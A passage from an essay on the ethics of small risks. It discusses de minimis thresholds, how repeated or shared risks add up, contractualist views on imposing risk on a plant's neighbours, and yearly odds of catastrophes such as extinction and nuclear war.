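or 1 in 112. This is about nine times OSHA's benchmark for a working life, and slightly more than the risk from living for 80 years at HSE's ceiling for the public.

Whether the employer may ignore the risk depends entirely on how somebody divides up the career.

| Unit of exposure | Risk per unit | May the employer ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.9 in a million | Yes |
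| One five-day week | 4.5 in a million | No |
| One year | 200 in a million | No |
| The whole career | 8,960 in a million | No |

If the chemical were five times as dangerous, the employer could still get below the threshold by calculating the risk per hour instead. Almost any continuing risk can be made small enough to ignore if it is divided into short enough periods.

Hazards that people face at the same time add up too, as with the 1,800 toxic chemicals in the median American's body. Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, described a "contributors dilemma" in which regulators must either accept every risk below the threshold, which allows people to be killed little by little, or control an enormous number of tiny hazards at great expense. She cited an estimate that the environment causes 90% of cancers, but such estimates usually count smoking and diet as environmental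 causes, so they are little evidence of the harm from exposures below regulators' thresholds.

She illustrated the dilemma with a story by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but all the villagers go hungry again. The story fits small losses that everybody shares better than small risks, because most people exposed to a small risk lose nothing while a few die.

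Even a single exposure can be divided into ignorable parts. Smith gives the example of a house with a 1 in 10,000 chance of asbestos in its walls, equally likely to be blue or brown. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000, the owner may not ignore the chance of releasing asbestos by drilling into a wall. But the chance is only 1 in 20,000 for each type, so an owner who lists the types separately may ignore both.

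Always using the most detailed list doesn't help, because an owner who distinguished every quantity and mixture of dust could make every outcome improbable, including the harmless ones, and would have nothing to base a decision on. One alternative is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other outcome. But if the list is so detailed that all the outcomes are about equally likely, the owner can't ignore any of them under that rule.

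The philosopher Derek Parfit considered ignoring small chances a mistake in "moral mathematics". Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, allowed that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But he asked whether a nuclear engineer would be irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people, which amounts to one death on average. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that a small chance should also not be ignored when people take it very many times. A threshold based only on probability leaves out the number of people at risk and the number of times the risk is taken, either of which can make up for a small probability.

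### Applying the threshold to a total

The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the total risk from one hazard, as EPA does when it uses lifetime figures. The worker's whole career then counts as a single risk of 0.9%, and the employer can't change the result by calculating the risk per hour. The rule also becomes much stricter, because each of the 10,000 days would have to carry a risk below 1 in 10 billion to keep the total below one in a million. Whether today's exposure can be ignored also depends on how long the worker will stay, which may be unknown.

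This repair does nothing about separate hazards. A regulator might therefore apply the threshold to a person's combined lifetime risk of death from all hazards, but then no risk could ever be ignored. Accidents and violence alone give the average person in England and Wales about a one-in-a-million chance of dying each day (one micromort), so everyone would exceed a one-in-a-million threshold almost at once.

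A regulator could instead set a budget for added risks, say 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime. That budget would allow 111 hazards at 0.9 in a million each, but not a 112th, even if that one were more useful than the others. Someone would also have to record each person's past exposures. Small risks could then no longer be ignored, because each would use up part of the budget.

The threshold could also apply to a whole policy and everybody it affects. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that something like this is necessary, because the number of deaths to expect from a given individual risk depends on the size of the population. If 100 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, probably none of them will die, but if 10²⁰ people each face a risk of one in a trillion, about 100 million would die.

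They then present defenders of the rule with a dilemma. Suppose a chemical gives each of a country's 10 million people a 0.9 in a million risk of death. On average it will kill nine people, and the chance of at least one death is over 99.9%. But if the country consists of 1,000 towns with 10,000 people each, the chance of a death in any one town is only 0.9%. Every town council could reasonably say that the chemical will probably kill nobody in its town, but if they all ignored it for that reason, someone in the country would almost certainly die.

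The decision therefore has to cover the whole country. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that it must also cover future exposure and the other chemicals likely to follow, which no real regulator could predict. This objection undermines a rule whose main attraction is that it saves people from estimating totals. It would go too far as an objection to every estimate of a total, since a regulator can learn a lot from a rough one.

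A threshold for a whole policy also gives little protection to small groups. If regulators ignored any policy expected to cause no more than 0.01 deaths, they could ignore a 1 in 10,000 risk to each of 100 people. Shrader-Frechette made a related objection to thresholds based on averages, which can hide higher risks to children, old people and the poor. A town's average risk could be 0.9 in a million even if one resident in a hundred faced a risk of 50 in a million. American tests based on the most exposed person partly solve this problem, though they can still miss people who are unusually sensitive.

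Another possible repair is to ignore a small risk only when the evidence about it is strong. The risk researchers Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice, and *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) is a response to them. Requiring strong evidence could prevent people from ignoring a risk that is actually large. But small risks would still add up, because the total of 10,000 small risks is the same however well each one is measured.

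### A rule for saving time

Adler asked whether a decision-maker with unlimited time and intelligence would ever use a threshold. If the aim is to make people's lives go as well as possible, the expected value of a policy is

*p* × (welfare if the outcome happens) + (1 − *p*) × (welfare if it does not)

where *p* is the probability of the outcome. As *p* gets smaller, the outcome counts for less, but there is no point at which it suddenly stops counting. An ideal decision-maker would therefore have no use for a threshold.

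Adler found no better support for thresholds in theories based on rights. Suppose somebody plays Russian roulette with another person for fun, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it kills the other person, the tiny probability is hardly an excuse. Driving to work may also carry a small risk of killing somebody, but the benefit of the trip justifies it. A threshold would excuse both acts because their risks are small.

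Real regulators have limited time, which Adler thought was the most promising defence of the rule. Suppose that a full study of a chemical costs $100,000 and that preventing a death is worth $10 million, about the value the NRC uses. If the chemical exposes 1,000 people to a lifetime risk of 0.9 in a million, removing the risk is worth only $9,000, far less than the study costs. If it exposes 340 million people, it will kill about 306 of them, and preventing those deaths is worth about $3 billion. The individual risk is the same in both cases, so the regulator should use expected deaths to decide whether to investigate.

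The objection that small risks add up is weaker against this use of the rule, because the cost of studying them adds up too. A thousand chemicals like the first would cause 0.9 deaths on average. Preventing them would be worth $9 million, but studying all the chemicals would cost $100 million. The total risk matters more if one measure, such as a filter that removes hundreds of pollutants, can deal with many hazards at once.

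Regulators cannot easily tell which thresholds are good enough, because finding out exactly what a threshold misses requires the full analysis it was meant to avoid. Adler concluded that some thresholds are probably justified, but that nobody had a good method for identifying them. Regulators could estimate how often a threshold makes them miss something important by fully analysing a random sample of the risks they screened out.

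Saving time does not justify ignoring a very small risk when the safer choice is obvious and costs nothing extra. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine an analyst who ranks playground paints by their health risks. Two paints are identical, except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the analyst ignores that risk completely, the two paints will rank equally, although one is plainly better.

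### Smith's appeal to normality

Smith thinks that ignoring small risks can be rational even for somebody with unlimited time. Suppose a stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if he refuses. The man thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real. If the war would kill several billion people, refusing would cause several deaths on average, so under the standard calculation he should hand over the wallet. Anyone could exploit this calculation by inventing a large enough disaster.

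In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call it "recklessness" to let tiny chances of huge payoffs determine a choice. They argue that it conflicts with very plausible principles about when one option is better than another. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to count every possibility, but regulators usually face a very different problem, because a one-in-a-million cancer risk across a whole country leads to an ordinary number of deaths.

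Smith's other example concerns headaches. Many people think it wrong to kill somebody, however many headaches that would prevent, yet they would drive to a pharmacy to cure a friend's headache. If a death is infinitely worse than a headache, then even a tiny chance that the drive kills somebody is infinitely worse too, and the drive is forbidden. A de minimis rule would allow the drive by ignoring that chance.

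But a rule based on probability would allow too much. Suppose the friend could get the painkillers only if an innocent person entered a lottery in which one ticket is fatal. With enough tickets, the lottery would be safer than the drive, but most people would still refuse to run it.

Smith's answer is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal and weigh the others by their probability as usual. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A death caused by the drive would need one, such as failed brakes or a pedestrian running into the road, but the fatal ticket coming up would not, since some ticket had to.

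This solves the asbestos problem, because the abnormality of "blue or brown" is simply that of the less abnormal of the two:

abnormality of (*A* or *B*) = the lower of the abnormality of *A* and the abnormality of *B*

Dividing an outcome into parts can't make all of it ignorable, so if the owner may not ignore asbestos in general, the owner must also take at least one of the two types into account.

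The same formula means that abnormal risks never add up, a problem that Smith recognised but did not solve. He imagined a damaged roof that rests on 20 supports and will collapse if any one fails. If each support has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is 18%. But if each failure is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the collapse, and somebody could move into the building without considering that risk.

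Smith's rule has a serious problem with continuing risks. If an accident at a plant would need a special explanation in any one year, the rule allows people to ignore the risk of an accident over 80 years or 800, however likely an accident becomes over that time. The rule gives the same verdict however someone divides the risk, but it ignores the total.

Cancer risks may fall outside the rule. If low doses of radiation cause cancer at random, a cancer is more like a losing ticket than a brake failure, and under Smith's approach the risk could never be ignored. The approach would then not support the one-in-a-million threshold for carcinogens, where regulators use the rule most.

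*Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) raises three objections to Smith's theory. The theory still ranks the two playground paints as equal if the children's condition is abnormal enough. It could let people ignore a disease that is cheap to treat, such as diabetes, because the condition is abnormal, even if it is not rare. It could also let them ignore the worst dangers, because an extreme level of radon in a building, for instance, is more abnormal than a moderate one.

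Smith replied in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that if two options come out equal, the decision-maker can break the tie by counting every risk. This gives the right answer for the paints, but only if they are otherwise exactly equal. If the dangerous paint cost a penny less, there would be no tie, and the theory would permit choosing it.

Smith's other replies depend on what the decision-maker knows. A person planning a holiday, with no symptoms and no known tick bite, may reasonably ignore the chance of having Lyme disease, but a bite would change that. High radon in a building would need a special explanation if tests had already cleared the building, but not just because average levels are low. Smith accepted that the theory sometimes permits people to ignore the risk of a disaster, and thought this was correct. For example, someone choosing between two shops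 should not worry that one route has a slightly higher chance of a collision with a diplomat's car that leads to nuclear war.

### Quinn's self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a different way for acceptable steps to lead to an unacceptable result in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that gives him a constant electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he seems to have a good reason to advance every week. By the end he is in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to turn the device off (White, 2017).

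The self-torturer's preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn proposed that the self-torturer choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though one more step will look attractive then. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), Quinn compared the case to smoking, where no single puff seems to matter but many can lead to lung cancer.

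One response is that some of the steps must make the pain worse even though the man can't tell. Parfit believed that pain can change too slightly to notice. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with his conclusion that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large groups, but found this argument for it highly questionable. One difficulty is that nobody can measure the harm of a step the victim can't feel.

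Small risks are easier to deal with because each has a size, even when nobody notices it. Suppose each of Quinn's steps carried a 0.9 in a million risk of death instead of a little more current. At $10 million per death, the risk in each step would be valued at $9, and the step would pay $10,000. All 1,000 steps would carry a total risk of 0.09% and pay $10 million, so somebody who thought one step worthwhile could reasonably take them all. If each step carried a 1 in 1,000 risk, the total risk would be 63%. The risk in each step would then be valued at about $10,000, as much as the step paid, so the man would have reason to hesitate at the first one.

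Money complicates the comparison, since an extra $10,000 means less to a man who already has millions. *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016), a philosophy blog post, points out that a few steps may therefore be worth taking even if a larger number are not. But the man can allow for this by checking, at each step, how much the next payment is worth to him.

The outcomes also differ, because everyone who reaches the last setting in Quinn's example suffers, whereas most people who run a long series of small risks come to no harm. The self-torturer keeps all the pain he has accumulated, but someone who survives 5,000 dangerous drives faces no further risk from them.

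The man in Quinn's example needs a plan for when to stop because each step seems harmless to him. Someone deciding about a small risk can usually avoid accepting too many such risks by giving each exposure its actual probability, however small, instead of rounding it down to zero.

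## Whether small risks may be imposed on others year after year

A hypothetical plant exposes each of a million neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death every year for 40 years, and saves each of them £50 a year on electricity. At HSE's 2001 value of £1 million for each death prevented, the risk costs each neighbour £10 a year. Each neighbour therefore gains a net £40 every year, even though the plant will kill about 400 of them over the 40 years.

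We assume for now that the same million people live there throughout and that their deaths are independent. The table shows the effect of adding years separately from the effect of adding people.

| Who runs the risk | Each person's total risk | Average number of deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person for 1 year | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 1 person for 40 years | 1 in 2,500 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
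| 1 million people for 1 year | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 million people for 40 years | 1 in 2,500 | 400 | almost exactly 100% |
| 40 million people for 1 year each | 1 in 100,000 | 400 | almost exactly 100% |

If the plant has a million neighbours, it will almost certainly kill at least one of them in the first year. Running it for 40 years instead of one multiplies the deaths by 40 and puts all of the extra risk on the same people.

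### Summing costs and benefits

A government that adds up costs and benefits would approve the plant, which saves £50 million a year and causes deaths valued at £10 million a year. Over 40 years, without discounting, the totals are £2 billion and £400 million. The result depends on the value placed on preventing a death. If that value were above £5 million, which is less than the NRC's figure of about $10 million, the plant would fail the test and also be a bad bargain for each neighbour.

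The total doesn't depend on who gains and who loses. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, objects that under this approach a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another. If the £50 savings went to a million people in a distant city, the total would be the same, but the neighbours would bear the risk of death without getting any of the benefit.

A defender of summing risks can start from the risks people take for themselves. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) compares three outcomes: one person dies, five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, or five million people each have a headache for a day. Norcross thinks the single death is better than the five million risks, which would kill five people on average and have less than a 1% chance of killing nobody. He also thinks the risks are better than the headaches,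 since it is reasonable to drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller despite the small risk of a fatal crash. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

If that is right, cheaper electricity could be worth 400 deaths. But the argument is only about which outcome is better, and someone can accept its conclusion and still think it wrong to impose the trade on other people.

### A right not to be put at risk

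In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. If imposing any chance of harm violates rights, the plant violates a million people's rights in its first year, and so does anybody who drives through the town. A right this strict would forbid almost everything. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

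Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that people have a right against risk in addition to their right not to be harmed. Without such a right, the plant infringes only the rights of the 400 people it kills, and its operator can't know who they are when deciding whether to open it. David McCarthy defended a right against risk in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), but held that people may sometimes infringe it. On his view, driving is permissible even though it puts others at risk, but somebody still has to decide whether £50 a year is enough to justify the plant.

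*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to preserve the right. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would permit the plant if it applied to each year but forbid it if it applied to all 40 years together. Rules for ignoring small risks have the same problem. The other way is to permit risky acts but require compensation. If each neighbour paid £10 of the yearly saving into a fund, the fund could give £1 million to each of the ten families bereaved in an average year. But the money would not reach the people who died, and it might be impossible to tell which deaths the plant had caused.

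The article finds serious practical problems with both methods. It concludes that the right seems untenable unless someone can justify a threshold for acceptable risk, because it would otherwise prohibit almost all action. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, looks for criteria that also respect the rights of people who impose risks. This approach is sensible because a ban on all risk would also take away the freedom of the people it is meant to protect.

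### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a presumption against exposing people to risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposed that exposing a person to risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each benefits from a system in which people may drive. A person doesn't have to gain from every source of risk, as long as the whole exchange is fair and benefits them.

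The neighbours gain from the plant, but whether the arrangement is equitable is a harder question. It might be equitable if every district had a similar hazard and they all shared the electricity. But suppose the country builds ten such plants beside one town. Each resident would save £500 a year and run a total risk of about 1 in 250, while people elsewhere would get electricity with no danger. The operator might also make £500 million a year from a plant that saves its neighbours £50 million between them. The neighbours would be better off with the plant than without it, but they could still reasonably complain about their share.

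Hansson's test therefore covers something that the sum of costs and benefits leaves out. The test's weakness is that people can disagree about what belongs to the system. A government that counts every benefit of living in an industrial country could show that almost any plant works to its neighbours' advantage.

### Justifying the plant to each neighbour

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), requires people to act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual objection decides. A million people who would each lose a little can't combine their objections to outweigh the objection of one person who would die.

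Contractualists disagree about when people make these objections. In the ex post form, which Scanlon originally defended, people object to what a principle ends up doing to them. In the ex ante form, as Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), they object to the prospects it gives them beforehand, so they give less weight to a possible harm the less likely it is.

The two forms lead to opposite conclusions about the plant. Judged ex post, running it is wrong because each of the 400 dies, while nobody else would lose more than £2,000 if the plant never opened. Running it for even one year would be wrong. Judged ex ante, nobody has a reason to object, because each neighbour gets £50 for bearing a risk valued at £10.

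Johann Frick defended the ex ante form in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If there were only one child, a parent would choose the second vaccine. Rüger illustrated this in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) by giving full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to the child, and the second is worth 9.99 (0.999 × 10).

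Frick argues that the same reasoning holds for each of the million children. About 1,000 will die, but the doctors can tell each child afterwards that "we did what was in your own best interest". Ex post contractualism implies that the doctors should instead have chosen the option that left every child with one paralysed leg. Scanlon later switched to the ex ante form.

The vaccine is easier to defend than the plant, because the children would all die if the doctors did nothing, whereas the neighbours start out safe. But the ex post form also seems to condemn many ordinary activities. Suikkanen notes that critics have used the same argument about aviation and bridge building, which kill a few people and are merely useful to the rest. A defender can reply that some people would die without them. If closing the plant would leave hospitals short of power and kill 500 patients, each patient's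 objection to closing it would be as strong as a neighbour's objection to running it. Scanlon allowed the larger group to be favoured when objections are equally strong, so the plant would be permissible.

### Where the ex ante form goes wrong

When everyone faces the same risk and gets the same benefit, ex ante contractualism gives the same answer as adding up risks and benefits across people. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many contractualist principles are really forms of aggregation, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risks.

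The ex ante form differs from summing when a small risk to many people is weighed against a definite loss to one. Suikkanen discusses a case in which a hidden mine is certain to injure one of 100 labourers. The only person who can remove it would catch pneumonia by doing so, and the pneumonia would be a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer has to discount the injury by 99% because each has only a 1% chance of suffering it. The helper therefore has the strongest objection and may refuse to remove the mine.

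The plant is a more extreme case. Suppose a landowner could end the danger by accepting a pipeline that would take £5,000 off the value of a field. No neighbour's share of the 40-year risk is worth more than £400, so under the theory the landowner could refuse and let 400 people die. The neighbours could solve the problem by paying the landowner half a penny each, but they have no claim to the pipeline if they can't arrange the payment.

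Frick concedes a similar point. In an example that Rüger discusses, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner or spend the money on making the mine safer for 100 future workers, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue the miner, because he faces certain death while each future worker faces only a small risk. But if there were 1,000 future workers and the money would save 20 of them, Frick thinks that ex ante contractualism goes too far and must be combined with another principle. Rüger objects that a theory is no longer worth much if its defenders can add other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

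Public health officials face the same choice between helping the people most at risk and saving the greatest number. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism fits many, but perhaps not all, intuitions about such choices.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If the plant's expected benefits to each person outweighed the risk even without a compensation fund, the operator has met the ex ante test and owes nothing more to the families of those who die. The neighbours might prefer a plant with a fund, but their preference doesn't show that anyone has a right to one.

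Suikkanen proposes a compromise that keeps the ex post perspective but also lets people object to having lived under a risk. Someone forced to play Russian roulette has a complaint even if the gun doesn't fire. Suikkanen argues that this addition can justify the riskier vaccine, because with the safer one each child is certain to suffer a serious harm. It would probably not justify the plant, because the neighbours who die would also have a complaint about the risk, and the only certain harm without the plant would be a larger electricity bill.

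### Does it matter whether anyone knows who will die?

Suppose the plant's emissions will kill 400 people with a rare gene within 40 years and harm no one else. As long as nobody knows who carries the gene, each neighbour's risk is still 1 in 2,500, and the ex ante form permits the plant. Once doctors identify the carriers, each of the 400 faces certain death for £50 a year, and running the plant becomes wrong under that form.

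This seems to reward operators for not finding out. Frick answers that ignorance is an excuse only if learning more would cost too much. Testing a town of a million people at £20 each would cost £20 million, which is cheap if it saves 400 lives. If the test cost £20,000 a person, the operator could go ahead without it.

Rüger thinks ignorance shouldn't matter even then, and imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. He will either shoot at one weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, which have thicker glass, so the hostages in them will survive but be slightly disfigured. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that this person's life comes first. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. Suppose disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. The expected value for each hostage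 is then 9.52 if the villain spares the weak box and 9.62 if he shoots at it. Ex ante contractualism therefore implies that he should kill somebody to spare the other 25 a minor injury, which is the kind of trade contractualism was supposed to prevent.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's objections to a risk only when objective chance determines who is harmed, not when we simply don't know who will be. A carrier of the gene could then object at full strength even before the test, but a neighbour who might die in a truly random accident could not. Rüger, however, doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level. If they don't, every eventual victim is like a carrier of the gene, and the proposal would forbid the plant however its accidents happen.

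### Judging the plant one stage at a time

Ex ante reasoning also seems to permit some obviously wrong policies. Scanlon considered one in which a government picks a few people at random and forces them to take part in dangerous medical experiments. Everyone could expect to gain beforehand, because the research would help all of them and each person's chance of being picked would be tiny.

Frick's solution is a "decomposition test". If a policy involves several voluntary acts at different times, each act must be justifiable to every person when it happens. The experiments fail this test when researchers take hold of an unwilling subject, because by then they know who will suffer.

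The plant can pass this test. At the start of each year, every neighbour faces the same 1 in 100,000 risk and gets another £50, and nobody knows who will die. But if a scan in the twentieth year showed that one neighbour's lungs were damaged and that further exposure would kill them, the operator could no longer justify exposing that person. The plant would also fail the test if the operator paid each neighbour £50 only once, when the plant opened. The first year would still be a good bargain, but each later year would bring a risk with no benefit.

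The test doesn't limit total deaths, so a plant that passes it every year also passes over 40 years or 400. The test protects people from policies that eventually single them out, and the plant never has to single anyone out.

### How repetition creates a contradiction

Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that two widely held principles conflict. One is that it is wrong to give small benefits to many people instead of saving a life. The other is that it is permissible to expose someone to a negligible risk of death to give them a small benefit, such as a lift to the airport.

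Dougherty imagines a poisoned patient who will have a headache and then die without treatment. A rescuer can bring either an antidote that is certain to save the patient but leaves the headache, or one that also cures the headache but has a one-in-a-billion chance of not working at all. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows:

1. The rescuer may choose the risky antidote for one patient.
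2. If so, the rescuer may choose it for any number of patients in turn.
3. With enough patients, it is nearly certain that about one in a billion will die and the others will lose their headaches.
4. If it is wrong to bring about an outcome, it is also wrong to make it nearly certain.
5. The rescuer may therefore cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving one life.

The conclusion contradicts the first principle. Between the second and third steps, repetition turns a chance that seemed negligible into a nearly certain death. With a billion patients, there is still a 37% chance that all of them survive, but with ten billion the chance is 1 in 22,000.

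*Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* (2017), an article in the journal *Utilitas*, replies that the second step is ambiguous. If "May" stands for "it is permissible that", and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the risky acts, the step could lead to either of two results:

- **Narrow:** May(*A*₁) and May(*A*₂) and … and May(*A*ₙ)
- **Wide:** May(*A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ)

The narrow version means that each act is permissible considered alone, while the wide version means that doing them all is permissible. Tolerance of small risks supports only the narrow version, but Dougherty needs the wide one to reach the contradiction. In simpler cases, the narrow version can be true when the wide one is false, as when doing either of two harmless things is fine but doing both breaks a promise. The article attributes the difference here to a constraint on imposing risk. If firing a gun at one person has a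 1 in 4 chance of causing serious harm, firing at two nearly doubles that chance, to 44%.

Dougherty had anticipated a reply of this kind. Someone who wonders whether they left the gas on should weigh only today's danger against the trouble of going back, regardless of how often they didn't go back last year. Similarly, a patient's risk from the antidote doesn't depend on how many others have received it. Dougherty contrasts this with a small lifeboat whose chance of sinking doubles with each extra child. Boarding a third child may be wrong even if boarding the first was fine, because the third child faces a higher risk.

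The plant is like the antidote if its danger is a random accident, and like the lifeboat if it emits a poison that builds up in the body, making each dose more dangerous than the last. In the random case, a limit on total deaths has an awkward result. Suppose nobody may cause more than 100 deaths for such a benefit. The plant must then close after ten years, although the neighbours would face the same risk and get the same benefit in the eleventh year as in the first.

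This is less awkward for a regulator than for Dougherty's rescuer. The rescuer meets one patient at a time, while a regulator who licenses the plant for 40 years decides about all 40 years at once. The regulator therefore has to answer the wide question of whether the whole series is permissible.

The *Utilitas* reply removes the contradiction but doesn't show that running the plant is permissible. If it is wrong to trade even one life for many small benefits, it is wrong to run the plant for even a single year, because that would make about ten deaths nearly certain. Anyone who wants to allow the plant has to give up or weaken the principle against such trades.

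Ex ante contractualism is one way to weaken the principle against letting one person die to spare many others a minor harm, because it forbids this only when it worsens somebody's prospects. Dougherty rejects this approach with another example. A machine will distribute antidotes at random to a billion poisoned people. The rescuer can make either a billion ordinary doses or one fewer dose of an antidote that also cures headaches. The second choice improves everyone's prospects if curing a headache is worth a one-in-a-billion risk of death, but it guarantees that one person dies. Dougherty thinks this choice is plainly wrong, and finds no satisfactory way to reconcile the two original principles. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar raises the same problem by asking whether people may keep taking small risks when they know that some will lead to deaths.

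People's intuitions about such small risks may be unreliable. Dougherty admits to thinking about a one-in-a-billion risk in much the same way as no risk at all. The plant's numbers are easier to grasp, since ten deaths a year in a city of a million is the kind of figure a local newspaper would report. Many people who would happily accept a lift to the airport might refuse to approve the plant.

### Consent, moving away and newcomers

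Because the risk continues, the operator could give the neighbours the latest estimate of the danger every year and ask whether they still accept the bargain. But a neighbour, unlike a volunteer in an infection trial, can't refuse the risk without stopping the plant for everybody. Even if each neighbour had a 99.999% chance of agreeing, the chance that all one million would agree in a given year is about 1 in 22,000. Unanimous consent is therefore impossible in practice, and a majority vote lets some people accept a risk on behalf of others.

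People who object can move, but only if they can afford to. A neighbour who felt £100 a year worse off because of the plant would lose £4,000 over 40 years by staying. If moving cost £10,000, that person would stay, and the operator could easily mistake this for consent. If the operator offered to pay moving costs, staying would be better evidence that people accepted the risk. If other people moved into the empty houses, the offer wouldn't reduce the number of deaths, but the newcomers would have chosen to live there, provided they knew about the risk.

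Continuing exposure also concentrates the danger on fewer people. If 40 million people each took a one-year turn living near the plant, just as many would die, but each person's risk would be 40 times lower. Summing gives the same result in both cases, and so does ex ante contractualism, as long as each year's £50 compensates for that year's risk. The cases can differ under Hansson's test, because taking turns shares the danger more fairly than leaving it with whoever already lives nearby.

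Children can't consent or move away, and they lose more from the same risk. If everybody would otherwise live to 80, a year of exposure shortens a ten-year-old's life by about six hours on average, and a 70-year-old's by less than one hour. Yet the £50 goes to whoever pays the electricity bill. A parent who decides for a child should compare the child's own risk with the child's own benefit, and the household's saving may not benefit the child enough to justify the risk.

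Some of the people at risk in the thirtieth year will not have been born when the regulator grants the licence. Contractualism can still consider their objections, because Scanlon's principles depend on the reasons that anyone who comes to be in a given position would have. Later residents are much worse off if the danger outlasts the benefit. Suppose the plant leaves contamination that exposes a million residents to a one-in-a-million risk of death each year for a century after it closes. About 100 more people would die, and none of the later residents would get cheaper electricity. Frick's test would then count against the plant unless the operator had set aside money to clean up the site or found another way to make the risk worthwhile for the people living there.

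## Yearly risks of a catastrophe that can happen only once

The imaginary plant kills about ten people a year, but everyone else carries on, so its operator can learn from each accident and the regulator can close it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it, and would also prevent all the later years that people might have lived.

If accidents can recur, multiplying the yearly chance by the number of years gives the average number of accidents. An event that ends everything can happen only once, so the relevant figure is the chance of avoiding it for all *n* years. At a constant yearly chance *p*, that is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average time until the event is about 1/*p* years, so cutting *p* from 1% to 0.1% lengthens it from about 100 years to 1,000.

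Any constant yearly chance, however small, makes the catastrophe almost certain eventually. If HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year were applied to human extinction, it would allow a 1% chance in a century and a 63% chance in 10,000 years.

### Stern's yearly chance of extinction

Economists usually discount later benefits, partly because people are impatient. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern rejected impatience as a reason to count future people for less. According to UK government guidance, the review found discounting for impatience ethically indefensible where a decision would transfer a lot of wealth from the future to the present and the transfer would be practically irreversible.

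The Stern Review gave later people less weight only because they may never exist. It put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. A benefit a hundred years away therefore counts for 90.5% as much as the same benefit today, before any adjustment for rising incomes.

Stern's team assumed the 0.1% rather than deriving it from a study of particular hazards. They admitted it seemed high, because humanity would be unlikely to have lasted this long at that rate. The chance of surviving even 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed, would be 1 in 22,000. This objection is weaker if most of the danger comes from recent inventions such as nuclear weapons.

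Economists argued more about the discounting than about extinction. *Comparing Time Present with Time Future* describes a "sharp controversy" over what many readers took as a call to cut the whole discount rate to 0.1%. Britain's official rate was then 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project and lower after that. At 3.5%, a benefit 30 years away counts for 36% as much as the same benefit today, compared with 97% at 0.1%. The actual gap between Stern's rate and the official one was smaller than this, because Stern also discounted for rising incomes.

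Taken literally, Stern's figure means everyone alive has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying in an extinction. That equals HSE's limit for workers and is ten times its limit for the public.

### Hellman's estimate for nuclear war

Martin Hellman, who has spent decades studying how nuclear deterrence might fail, estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the chance of a major nuclear war is about 1% a year. Such a war could end civilisation as people know it but would probably leave survivors, so the 1% is not an estimate of the risk of extinction.

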